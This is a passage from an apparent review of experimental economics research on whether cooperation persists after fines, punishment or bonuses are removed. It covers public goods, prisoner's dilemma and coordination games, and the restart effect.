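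The first stage used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the cooperative environment, each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other nothing. After each round, the same two players met again with probability 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the other environment, the probability was 1/8, for an average of 1.14 rounds, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 6.

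The length of the game determines whether cooperation or defection earns more. In the long games, two players who keep cooperating can expect 4 × 8 = 32 units each. A player who defects from the start can expect 5 + 7 = 12 if the partner retaliates for the rest of the game. In the short games, steady cooperation earns about 4.6 units and defection about 6.1, because the partner rarely gets a chance to retaliate.

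Ninety-six people took part at Harvard, 44 of them in the cooperative environment. Both groups played just over 50 rounds, split into 10 long games for the cooperative group and 45 short ones for the other, with a new partner for each game. Cooperation averaged about 71 percent in the long games and 15 percent in the short ones. Players in the short games started with more money so that differences in earnings would not affect how generous people were later.

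In the second stage, people played anonymous games once each and didn't learn the results until the end. One was a public goods game. In the trust game, a trustor decides whether to give 50 units to a trustee, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of 100 units, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 units and the other has to accept the division. The table shows the average amount people transferred as a share of the maximum possible.

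| Decision | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Public goods contribution | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Trustee's return | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Trustor's transfer | 54.6% | 46.2% |
| Ultimatum offer | 38.3% | 35.0% |

All the differences except the trustor's were statistically significant. The difference in dictators' gifts is the most informative. Players may contribute to a public good because they hope others will too, or make a fair ultimatum offer because they fear refusal. But the recipient of a dictator's gift makes no decision, so a change in what people expect others to do can't explain larger gifts.

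Dictators knew that the recipient had also taken part in the first stage, so those who had met mostly defectors might have thought the recipient was selfish and deserved little. Peysakhovich and Rand largely ruled out this explanation with an online experiment on 237 Americans. Participants played four repeated games against partners who had committed in advance either to copying the participant's last move or to always defecting. They then divided 80 cents with a stranger who had not played in the earlier games and would receive nothing else. Participants gave 27.4 percent after playing against partners who copied them and 16.5 percent after playing against partners who always defected.

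The online replication also avoids a weakness of the laboratory study. Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to one environment or the other, three to each. People in the same session influence one another, so the laboratory study in effect compares three groups with three. In the replication, each participant played against fixed strategies and so counted as a separate observation.

To test whether intuition was responsible, Peysakhovich and Rand gave the laboratory participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, the ages of Mark and Adam add up to 28 and Mark is 20 years older. Many people answer that Adam is 8, but he is 4. Among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, those from the long games transferred 16 percentage points more than those from the short games. Among the 31 who got all three right, those from the long games transferred about 3 points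 less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern. But 31 people is a small sample to split between two environments, and people who solve such puzzles may differ from others in more ways than their readiness to stop and think.

A second laboratory experiment, with 122 people, tested whether the first stage also changed how people responded to selfishness in others. Participants could spend up to 20 units to reduce the earnings of a stranger who had treated a third person badly. The regression results imply that those from the cooperative environment spent about 9 units on punishing the most selfish behaviour, and those from the other environment about 7. Those from the cooperative environment also cut their spending more sharply as the stranger's behaviour improved. Peysakhovich and Rand interpreted this as a sign of an internalized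 norm, because practice at cooperating should not by itself make people more willing to punish.

The "institution" that made cooperation profitable in the experiment was repetition. Nobody fined or monitored the players. A partner could retaliate by defecting, which works somewhat like peer punishment, but no authority had signalled that the players needed controlling. Players could also credit a cooperative partner with goodwill more easily than they could have under a fine. Distrust and crowding-out, the two mechanisms that the opposing view relies on, therefore had little chance to operate. The experiment also had no group that skipped the first stage, so the gap could have arisen because the long games made people more generous, because the short games made them less generous, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge this, and they cite experiments in which other institutions had no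 effect or a negative effect on later behaviour.

### From fines to gifts

Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to good norms*, used a fine instead of repetition. They recruited 516 Americans online to play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three, with 140 points each per round. Some groups played without a sanction. In the others, players had a chance of between 5 and 20 percent of being inspected, and inspected players lost 1.5 points for each point they had withheld. Afterwards everyone played a dictator game and a third-party punishment game with people they had not met before.

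The fines nearly doubled contributions, from 46 percent of the endowment to 83 percent, and a 5 percent chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20 percent chance. In the dictator game, people who had played under a fine gave away 32.4 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for those who had not. The increase came from more people giving something, not from larger amounts per giver.

This comparison is closer to the question of withdrawal than the one in *Habits of Virtue*, because it is between people who had faced a sanction and people who had not. The after-effect is positive, and it appears in a new game with new people. Players had mostly chosen the maximum of 140 points in the first game, whereas the typical gift in the second was half of 1,400, so they were not just repeating their earlier choice. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) likewise found that enforcing cooperation in one public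 goods game raised it in another without enforcement.

However, the fines were too small to make contributing profitable. A player who kept a point gained 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the version of the game, and even under the strictest inspection the expected fine was only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people adopt the behaviour that benefits them, but in any single round free-riding still earned more points. Contributing may have benefited players indirectly, by encouraging the other two to continue. The fine may also have worked mainly by showing players what the experimenter expected of them, which then influenced their choices in the dictator game.

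Stagnaro and colleagues used the punishment game to test whether the fine had created a norm or only a habit. If players had learned from the fine that selfishness is wrong, they should have spent more on punishing it later. If they had only picked up a habit of sharing, they had no reason to punish more, because nothing in the first game had rewarded punishing. People who had played under a fine spent about 28 percent of their endowment on punishment, and the others spent about 25 percent. This difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers favour the habit explanation.

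Their result seems to contradict the earlier finding on punishment, but the order of the games may explain the difference. The fine did increase punishment among the half of participants who played the dictator game just before the punishment game. In *Habits of Virtue*, too, participants had always made their own decision as dictator just before they could punish one. People may feel hypocritical punishing a selfish stranger if they have just been selfish themselves, but not if they have just been generous. On this reading, the first stage changed how much people gave, and their giving then changed how much they punished. The fine raised gifts by almost 12 percentage points when the dictator game came first, but by less than 3 when it came second. This difference could be chance, though it would also fit an effect that fades within minutes.

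Stagnaro and colleagues also looked for the pattern outside the laboratory, in two surveys, one of 707 Americans and one of 1,705. People with more confidence in the police and the courts gave slightly more in a dictator game. The correlation was about 0.08 in each survey, so confidence in institutions accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in giving. The correlation may also arise because generous people are more inclined to trust the police.

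The evidence is less favourable to this view when players stay in the same game. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Falkinger and colleagues in which a sanction produced high contributions that lasted for the first rounds after its removal, then fell quickly. Mekvabishvili (2021), in *Can Formal Institutions Lead to the Spillover Effect of Cooperation?*, tested the prediction with a much harsher fine. His 121 participants, most of them from Tbilisi State University in Georgia, played in fixed groups of four with 20 tokens a round. For ten rounds, players in the sanctioned groups faced a 90 percent chance of inspection and, if inspected, a 90 percent chance of losing two tokens for each token they kept. The expected fine was therefore 1.62 tokens per token kept, while the gain from keeping it was 0.625.

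Contributions reached 92 percent under Mekvabishvili's fine. In the ten rounds after it ended, they averaged 8.8 tokens, while groups that had never faced it averaged 14.1, the opposite of what the habit view predicts. The comparison is unfair to the fine, though, because the unsanctioned groups were in their first ten rounds and the others were in their second ten. The unsanctioned groups were also unusually generous, contributing more on average than any of the 16 populations Herrmann and colleagues had studied. Still, a gap of more than five tokens makes a strong habit unlikely. Stagnaro and colleagues had wondered whether their own fine was mild enough to preserve people's goodwill, and whether a harsher one would crowd it out. Mekvabishvili's result fits that conjecture, although he did not compare harsh fines with mild ones.

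### When the same people play both kinds of game

Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, followed 168 people through a change of environment. Each participant played 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short ones, with the same two probabilities of meeting again as in *Habits of Virtue*. Half played the long games first. They all also played a dictator game at the beginning and another at the end.

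When players moved from long games to short ones, cooperation fell only from 0.48 in the last long round to 0.40 in the first short one. It then declined quickly as players found that cooperating no longer benefited them. When players moved from short games to long ones, cooperation rose immediately from 0.18 to 0.55.

People who began the experiment with short games cooperated in their first round at about the same rate as those who had switched from long games, and their cooperation declined in a similar way. The long games therefore did not measurably raise initial cooperation in the short games, so the small initial drop after the switch does not show that players had formed a habit of cooperating. Over all the short rounds, players who had come from the long games cooperated less than those who had not. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the change of rules made it clear to the players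 who switched that cooperation could not last.

Arechar and colleagues interpret the similar start as a sign that daily life resembles the long games, so both groups arrived with the same cooperative habit. That is possible, and it would mean that 25 rounds in a laboratory add little to a lifetime of experience. They also mention a simpler possibility, that people play more or less at random in an unfamiliar game until they settle on what they prefer, but they think some of the differences between the two orders are evidence against it.

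The dictator game results don't support the habit view either. At the end of the session, people who had played the long games first gave 19.58 units out of 100, and people who had played them second gave 18.95. The second group should have given more if the most recent environment shaped generosity. In both groups, gifts were 5.67 units lower than at the beginning.

This doesn't directly contradict *Habits of Virtue*, because Peysakhovich and Rand compared people who had known only one environment. In the later experiment, everyone had experienced both by the time of the final gift, and only the order differed. If habits build up from all of a person's recent experience, the two groups should have given about the same, as they did. The experiment is therefore evidence against a habit that follows the latest environment, but one that accumulates slowly remains possible. Giving may have fallen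 overall because bad experiences weigh more than good ones, as Arechar and colleagues propose, or just because people give less when they play a dictator game for the second time.

Arechar and colleagues offer another explanation, that their long games were not cooperative enough to create a habit. Cooperation in those games was roughly 55 percent, compared with what they give as roughly 90 percent in *Habits of Virtue*. The 90 percent figure is closer to the rate at the end of that paper's first stage than to the stage's average of about 71 percent. In the second experiment of *Habits of Virtue*, cooperation in the long games averaged only 58 percent, yet the effect on punishment still appeared, so a low rate of cooperation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The amount of practice may also matter, since participants in the 2018 study played about half as many rounds of long games as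 those in the first experiment of *Habits of Virtue*.

### Unlearning the habit

If generosity in the laboratory is a habit from daily life, people should lose it as they get used to the laboratory. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues tested this in *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation* (2018) by inviting the same people to two separate sessions. In each session, participants decided whether to share windfalls with anonymous strangers, and then privately decided how much of their earnings to give to charity. Nobody thanked them for being generous or criticized them for being mean. People shared and donated less in the second session.

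McAuliffe and colleagues found that cooperation declined over time in games where generosity brought nothing back, but not in games where cooperating could still serve people's own interests. This is what one would expect if people were learning which choices benefit them. Boredom or a general loss of goodwill could also reduce cooperation, but would probably do so in both kinds of game.

In *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, McAuliffe leaves open what participants who gave less the second time had learned. They may have formed a new habit for the laboratory, or they may have thought the decision through. Those who kept giving may have valued generosity for its own sake, or they may have been slower to learn. This difference matters when sanctions are withdrawn, because slow learners would eventually stop cooperating, while people who value generosity might not.

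Online experiments show a similar effect of experience. Supporters of the social heuristics hypothesis often test it by making people decide quickly, which should favour the default. Stagnaro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 experiments in which encouraging intuition over deliberation increased cooperation. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, tried several times to find this effect and failed. They note that it also shrank and then vanished in Rand's own online studies, at a time when the typical American participant on the platform reported having already taken part in ten public goods experiments. According to *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, this is expected because experienced players have had the chance to adjust their intuitions.

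The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* describes a version in which people intuitively cooperate or defect depending on which has served them well in the past. Finding intuitive cooperation supports this version, but a failure to find it can be attributed to the participants' history. Experiments that create this history, as *Habits of Virtue* did, are therefore more informative than those that only vary how fast people decide.

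*Rethinking spontaneous giving* questions a different step in the argument, the transfer of a rule from one setting to another. People must first notice that the two settings are alike, which may itself take some thought. If so, habits would be less likely to carry over between dissimilar situations. This is less of a problem when a sanction is removed from a game that otherwise stays the same.

How long a habit lasts also seems to depend on how well cooperation works in the new situation. In *Dynamic influences on cooperation in a social dilemma* (Bruin, Dekker and Groot, 2019), people who had first worked repeatedly with a single partner carried their cooperative approach over to new partners. Where success was harder with unfamiliar partners, they gradually became more competitive.

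### When a short-lived habit matters

Peysakhovich and Rand accept that such effects can fade fast, but give two reasons why they may still matter. The first is that people outside the laboratory spend most of their time under the rules that formed their habits. Someone who deals all day with colleagues who can reward or retaliate keeps renewing a habit of cooperating, which carries over to the occasional encounter where nobody can do either. This argument applies to gaps in enforcement. It gives little reason to expect cooperation to last if enforcement ends for good, because nothing would renew the habit.

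The second reason, which applies even then, is that in some situations cooperation can sustain itself once enough people cooperate, and a brief habit may be enough to get a group over that threshold. In the public goods game, much depends on how people respond to one another. Fischbacher and Gächter estimate that players match only 0.425 of each extra token that others contribute. Suppose that habit gives a formerly fined group a lead of 8 tokens in the first round without the fine, and that players expect others to repeat their last contribution. The lead shrinks to 3.4 tokens in the next round, then to 1.4, then to 0.6. If players matched each other token for token, the lead would not shrink.

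## The view that cooperation follows present incentives

The third view explains behavior after sanctions end by payoffs, without appealing to lost trust or new habits. When a fine ends, free-riding becomes profitable again, so people resume it. Temporary sanctions can still have lasting effects on this view, because in some games people who have begun to cooperate have no financial reason to stop.

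### Two games that differ in one number

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can earn more by changing only their own choice. What should happen after a sanction is withdrawn depends largely on whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without it. In the two games below, two players choose at the same time. The numbers are the earnings of the player whose options are on the left.

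| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 1 |
| Free-ride | 8 | 3 |

| Coordination game | Other cooperates | Other free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 1 |
| Free-ride | 5 | 3 |

The games differ only in what a player earns by free-riding on someone who cooperates, which is 8 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, free-riding earns 2 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual free-riding is the only equilibrium. In the coordination game, free-riding is still better against a free-rider but earns 1 less than cooperating against a cooperator, so mutual free-riding and mutual cooperation are both equilibria.

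Suppose an experimenter fines free-riders 3. Cooperating becomes the better choice in both games, and both pairs of players start to cooperate. When the fine ends, a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 by stopping, even if the other player is certain to continue. In the coordination game, a player who expects the other to continue would lose 1 by stopping. A temporary fine can therefore change behavior permanently in the coordination game, even if the players' preferences stay the same.

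Distrust also matters less in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who realizes that the other cooperated only because of the fine should expect free-riding once the fine is removed. In the coordination game, even a selfish partner will keep cooperating if sufficiently confident that the first player will too. If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 1 + 5*p* on average and free-riding earns 3 + 2*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above two thirds.

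The public goods game is of the first kind, and repeating it for a known number of rounds does not give selfish players a reason to contribute. They contribute nothing in the last round because there are no later rounds to influence. They can foresee this in the second-last round, so they have no reason to contribute then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment so that this argument, called backward induction, predicts zero contributions with or without peer punishment.

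The prediction failed badly under punishment, where 82.5 percent of the players in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens in the last round. The view is therefore wrong if it assumes that everyone is selfish. Fehr and Gächter propose instead that some players are selfish and others are conditional cooperators who will also pay to punish free-riders. While punishment is available, the selfish players contribute to avoid it. Once it is gone, the only way to retaliate against a free-rider is to stop contributing, which also hurts everyone who is still cooperating.

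Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt that formalises this view. In the model, a minority of selfish players can be enough to prevent cooperation among a fair-minded majority when punishment is unavailable, but even a minority of fair-minded players can enforce full cooperation when they can punish. Adding or removing punishment can therefore move a group between full cooperation and none without changing its members' motives.

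### Withdrawal where free-riding always pays

Three of Fehr and Gächter's five sessions began with the punishment condition. Two of these used reshuffled groups, and one used four fixed groups. The figures are average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | Last round with punishment | All ten rounds without | Last round without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled, session 1 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Reshuffled, session 2 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
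| Fixed group 1 | 19.5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Fixed group 2 | 19.3 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Fixed group 3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Fixed group 4 | 13.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 |

Contributions fell steeply in every row, including the one for group 3, whose members had all been contributing everything. The average in fixed groups fell from 18.1 tokens to 3.6. Players who played without punishment first ended their ten rounds at about the same level, with 3.0 tokens in fixed groups and 2.0 in reshuffled ones. With so few groups, small differences mean little, but there is no sign that ten rounds of near-complete cooperation made the final level much higher or lower.

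The behaviour of individual players also fits the view. Fehr and Gächter classed players as free-riders if they contributed nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. Free-riders made up 20 percent of players in fixed groups and 53 percent in reshuffled groups. The same people contributed 10 to 12 tokens more per round when others could punish them. In fixed groups, players who were punished after contributing less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

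A later public goods experiment, *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, found a similar pattern with fines. It compared a monetary punishment with a non-monetary reward and a message urging people to contribute. The punishment produced the highest contributions, but they dropped suddenly when it ended.

Bruttel and Friehe (2011), in *Path dependence in public-good games*, asked whether strong incentives at the start could lead a group to keep cooperating later. Their 164 students in Konstanz played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with peer punishment available throughout. In the control groups, each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every member, and taking one point from another player cost half a point. For the first ten rounds, a second set of groups had a return of 0.5 tokens, and a third set could punish at half the usual cost. From round 11, all groups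 played under the control groups' rules.

The higher return raised contributions while it lasted, and these groups still gave more than the controls in rounds 11 and 12. From round 13, the difference was not statistically significant. Cheap punishment did not significantly raise contributions even in the first ten rounds, so its lack of a lasting effect is not very informative.

The published version, *Can short-term incentives induce long-lasting cooperation?* (2014), stresses a less expected result, that cooperation in both sets of groups eventually trended below the control level. If only present incentives mattered, contributions should have fallen to the control level and stayed there. But the evidence that they fell below it is weak. Bruttel and Friehe found that contributions were declining in significantly more of these groups than of the control groups over the last five rounds,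 though contributions in rounds 19 and 20 did not differ significantly from those in the control groups.

This change also reduced incentives rather than fully withdrawing a sanction, since players could still punish each other after round 10. The incentive that worked was a better return on cooperation, which gives players less reason than a fine does to suspect each other's motives. The experiment shows that a cooperative start can wear off within three rounds even under these fairly favourable conditions.

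### Withdrawal where cooperation can sustain itself

The best-known evidence that a temporary incentive can have lasting effects comes from a coordination game. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, had students in Barcelona and Cleveland play the employees of a four-person firm in which the least hard-working employee determines output, as the slowest worker does on an assembly line. Each employee chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

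200 − 5 × own effort + bonus rate × lowest effort in the firm

With a bonus rate of 6, everyone earns 200 if all four choose 0 and 240 if all choose 40. Both outcomes are equilibria, but choosing 40 is risky because an employee who does so earns nothing if anyone else chooses 0. Choosing 40 earns more on average than choosing 0 only if the chance that all three colleagues also choose 40 is above five sixths, which requires being about 94 percent sure of each colleague. With a bonus rate of 14, the required confidence in each colleague falls to about 71 percent.

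The firms stayed together for 30 rounds, with a bonus rate of 6 in the first ten. By round 10, the minimum effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms. Brandts and Cooper then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms for the next ten rounds, and 33 of them ended that period with a higher minimum effort than before. In firms that paused at the same point but kept the rate of 6, individual employees briefly tried harder, but the minimum did not rise, so the pause alone does not explain the improvement.

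The size of the increase made no clear difference, which a simple theory of incentives doesn't easily explain. A bonus rate of 8 worked at least as well as a rate of 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus worked mainly as a signal. Most employees could see that they would all be better off at 40 hours, but nobody wanted to raise their hours alone, and the announcement gave them an occasion to try it together.

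For the last ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper reduced the rate from 14 to 10 in nine firms and back to 6 in ten others. Average minimum effort rose a little at 10 and fell sharply at 6, though not to its original level. In their published 2006 article, they conclude that reductions in the incentive had little effect once groups had coordinated on high effort. This describes the smaller cut fairly, but after the full cut the firms' effort levels diverged.

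Eight of the ten firms that went back to 6 had a minimum above zero at the time of the cut. In two of them, all four employees stayed at 40 hours to the end. In the other six, at least one employee immediately dropped below the firm's previous minimum. Two of these six recovered because the other employees kept up their effort until the one who had dropped raised theirs again. In the remaining four, half of the eight, colleagues responded by cutting their own effort, and the firm settled at a lower level.

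The payoffs help to explain this. At a rate of 10, high effort is worthwhile if an employee is about 79 percent sure that each colleague will also make a high effort, and ten successful rounds can easily provide that confidence. At a rate of 6, the employee again needs to be 94 percent sure, and a single lapse may destroy that confidence.

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, got a less encouraging result from a similar game. They let groups fall into the low-effort equilibrium, then introduced a temporary bonus or penalty. Some incentives were large and others token, and some applied only to the best outcome while others applied more broadly. All of them improved coordination while in place, but groups tended to return to low effort after they were removed.

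Several differences in design may account for this. Hamman and colleagues used a flat sum that the whole group received or lost depending on whether its effort was high enough. Brandts and Cooper's bonus grew with every increase in the minimum effort. After a cut, employees earned a smaller bonus by the same formula, and even the lowest rate rewarded high effort. People may be more likely to see the end of a flat bonus as removing their reason to cooperate. Some of Brandts and Cooper's firms also faced only a partial cut, which makes the overall results look better than those from full withdrawals alone.

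What players can see probably matters too. Brandts and Cooper showed employees the effort of everyone in the firm, whereas earlier experiments with this kind of game had shown only the minimum. A player who sees the minimum fall from 40 to 0 can't tell whether one colleague has slipped or all three have given up. In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper found that groups who saw only the minimum were much less likely to escape from low effort when the bonus rose. Such groups would probably also find it harder to survive a lapse after a bonus ended, although nobody can isolate the cause by comparing two experiments that differ in several ways.

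*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) also found mixed results, after temporarily subsidizing two of the six players in a coordination game. Once the subsidy ended, coordination stayed high in most groups whose payoffs depended partly on chance but declined in groups whose payoffs did not. A cooperative equilibrium thus makes lasting cooperation possible, but cooperation may still decline.

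### Cartels and taxpayers

Cooperation can also be an equilibrium when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated with no known end. For example, a firm that undercuts its rivals on price gains customers today but may start a price war. Once all the firms charge a high price, each may therefore have a selfish reason to keep charging it, but the difficulty is getting them all to raise prices together.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared experimental markets in which firms could and could not talk to each other. Talking raised profits, and the firms kept colluding successfully after the experimenters disabled communication. The experiment removed communication rather than a sanction, and the cooperation it studied harms customers. But the result fits the account that Brandts and Cooper's bonus worked as a signal, in which people need help to reach an agreement but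 may be able to keep it after the help ends.

Kamm, Koch and Nikiforakis, in *The ghost of institutions past*, studied tax evasion in an experiment with several equilibria. Several equilibria can arise if, for example, inspectors have time to examine only a few people, because each evader is then less likely to be caught when many others evade. The results suggest that a history of weak institutions can hold back compliance after the institutions improve, while a history of good ones only partly protects compliance when they get worse. Brandts and Cooper found roughly the opposite, since their groups left a bad equilibrium fairly easily and a good one more slowly. In the tax experiment, a poll of the whole society helped people overcome a bad history, presumably by showing them that others were willing to comply.

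### Gradual decline and groups that hold out

The view explains why contributions to a public good fall after a sanction ends, but its simplest form predicts that they fall at once, because a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing in the first round without punishment. But contributions kept falling for eight rounds in Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups, and cooperation also outlasted the incentive for a while in experiments by Lefebvre and Stenger and by Arechar and colleagues.

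Selfish players might contribute for a while to encourage the others, which is profitable only if the others match them closely enough. In the standard game, an extra token costs the contributor 0.6 tokens. If the other three players each give exactly the average of what the rest gave in the previous round, the extra token leads them to give one more token in total in the next round and two thirds of a token in the round after. The contributor gets back 0.4 of this, or 0.67 tokens, slightly more than the extra token cost. But if they give only 0.425 of that average, as Fischbacher and Gächter estimate, the contributor gets back at most 0.24 tokens, however long the game lasts.

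So encouraging others is worthwhile only in groups whose members match each other unusually closely. Encouragement also cannot explain the gradual decline in cooperation in reshuffled groups, where players were very unlikely to meet the same people in the next round.

Slow-moving expectations are a better explanation, because conditional cooperators who have just seen high contributions will expect them to continue for a while. Bruttel and Friehe found some direct evidence of this when they asked players at the start of round 11 what they expected others to give over the next ten rounds. Players who had been able to punish cheaply expected others to give significantly more than those others actually gave. Past enforcement can therefore affect contributions for some rounds even if it leaves people's motives unchanged.

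Motives also help to explain why some people keep contributing. Fehr and Gächter's third fixed group gave an average of 6.3 tokens in its last round, and the published average and standard deviation fit only contributions of 20, 5, 0 and 0. One player was therefore still giving everything after ten rounds without punishment. Neither money nor optimism about the other three players can explain that choice.

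Whole groups could keep cooperating without sanctions if their members dislike exploiting each other. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma feels guilt worth 3 units after free-riding on a cooperator. The payoff of 8 is then worth only 5, which turns the dilemma into the coordination game. Two such players can keep cooperating after a fine ends for the same reason that Brandts and Cooper's best firms stayed at 40 hours. However, a selfish partner still faces the dilemma and will free-ride.

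Groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators should be rare in the public goods game. If groups of four form at random from a population like Fischbacher and Gächter's students, 55 percent of whom were conditional cooperators, only about 9 percent will be of this kind. This fits the general pattern, in which average contributions fall a long way but seldom reach zero.

Once the view allows for guilt and expectations, it is harder to distinguish from its rivals, because a sanction could change either of them. It still differs in assuming that enforcement leaves people's motives unchanged. Some findings are hard to reconcile with that assumption. Bruttel and Friehe cite a trust experiment by Bohnet and Huck in which people first played ten rounds with either the same partner or changing strangers. Afterwards, in one-off encounters with strangers, those who had kept the same partner were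 more trusting and more trustworthy. Higher expectations could explain the extra trust, but they don't as easily explain the extra trustworthiness, because a person who has already received a stranger's money doesn't need to predict anything when deciding how much to return.

Tax compliance is also difficult for this view to explain. *On the path dependence of tax compliance* (Bruttel and Friehe, 2014) compared people who faced the same chance of an audit and the same fine but had different histories of enforcement. The earlier rules still affected how much income people declared. One person's earnings did not depend on what others declared, so beliefs about other players cannot explain the effect. Bruttel and Friehe suggest that people judge outcomes against what they are used to. A moderate fine might then seem light to someone who was used to a heavy one, so the same present incentive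 would affect people differently depending on their past.

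## What the sanctioned groups should be compared with

Each of the three views has some experimental support, partly because the experiments use different comparisons. Sanctioned groups are usually compared with control groups that play the same number of rounds without ever being sanctioned. But withdrawing sanctions interrupts the game for the sanctioned groups, while the control groups often play straight through, so some of the difference between them may come from the interruption.

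### One experiment, two answers

The choice of comparison matters a great deal in Lefebvre and Stenger's experiment. Two hundred people in Strasbourg played Fehr and Gächter's public goods game for 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Ten groups never had an incentive. In each of four other conditions, ten groups had one for 15 rounds and then played 15 rounds without it. The instructions included this schedule from the start.

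Under monetary punishment, participants could give each other points, each of which cost the giver a quarter of a token and the target one token. Under non-monetary punishment, points cost nothing and only expressed disapproval. The two reward conditions worked the same way, except that monetary points gave the target a token and non-monetary points expressed approval. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

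| | Rounds 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Monetary punishment | 15.9 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Non-monetary punishment | 14.4 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Monetary reward | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Non-monetary reward | 15.7 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

Groups with monetary punishment gave 14.3 tokens in the last five rounds before punishment ended, 10.7 in the next five and 7.4 in the final five. Over the same rounds, contributions in the control fell from 5.1 to 3.8 to 2.0. Compared with the control in the same rounds, the after-effect is +6.9 tokens at first and still +5.4 at the end, more than a quarter of the endowment. This looks like strong support for the view that enforced cooperation lasts.

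However, round 16 began a new part of the experiment for these groups, whereas nothing changed for the control. Lefebvre and Stenger therefore also compared the groups with the control's first rounds. The control had started at 9.9 tokens, which was not significantly different from the groups' 10.7 (p = 0.512). After withdrawal, the groups may simply have behaved much as any group does at the start of a game, and Lefebvre and Stenger accept that they can't rule this out.

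They can't establish it either. With ten groups per condition, an experiment is likely to detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The formerly punished groups also declined more slowly than the control had in its first 15 rounds, so their lead over it grew from 0.8 tokens to 1.8 and then 2.3. A restart alone doesn't easily explain this growing lead, though chance could.

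For non-monetary punishment, the estimated effect is positive or negative depending on the comparison. In the five rounds after withdrawal, the sanctioned groups gave 3.7 tokens more than the control groups gave in the same rounds, which suggests that disapproval builds cooperation. But they gave 2.4 tokens fewer than the control groups had given in their first five rounds (p = 0.048), which suggests that disapproval damages it.

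### The restart effect

Economists came across the restart effect while testing whether contributions fall because players learn to free-ride. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, had groups of five play ten rounds, then unexpectedly told them they would play again. Contributions jumped in fixed groups, but the budget allowed only three more rounds (Andreoni and Croson 2008, *Partners versus Strangers*). Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, replicated the experiment with ten rounds after the restart. Contributions jumped again, then fell even lower than before the restart. In both experiments, the jump was much larger in fixed groups, the kind Lefebvre and Stenger used, than in reshuffled ones.

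A restart alone can raise contributions as much as a sanction does. In *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, Chaudhuri (2018) restarted the game twice with students in Auckland who had never faced a sanction. In one condition, contributions rose from 22 percent of the endowment in round 10 to 68 percent in round 11, and from 53 to 73 percent at the second restart. By comparison, Lefebvre and Stenger's groups gave about 54 percent in the five rounds after monetary punishment ended.

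Chaudhuri's players kept the same partners between restarts but got new ones at each restart. Earlier evidence suggests changing partners at a restart weakens the restart effect somewhat. When players also had to predict what others would give, the first jump in contributions was much smaller, from 25 percent to 39 percent. Their predictions rose too, from 3.4 to 4.3 tokens out of 10, so Chaudhuri attributes the effect to renewed optimism. When partners changed every round, neither predictions nor contributions rose significantly.

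Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, argues that the jump in contributions after a restart doesn't come from altruism. The jump disappeared when players could not see each other's contributions, which suggests that they had been trying to influence their partners. It still occurred among players who knew that their partners were computers, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the payoffs. An experimenter can measure an after-effect of sanctions without knowing what causes the jump, because a control group that gets the same fresh start should show it too.

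Participants did not expect these restarts, whereas Lefebvre and Stenger had announced theirs. An announced break can still raise contributions, though perhaps by less. In *Not just like starting over* (Brandts, Rott and Solà, 2015), 15 groups knew from the outset that they would play three parts of 12 rounds each, with one member always contributing first. Contributions rose at the first break by 7 tokens out of 40, or 3.5 out of 20. The rise at the second break, 5.9 tokens out of 40, was not statistically significant.

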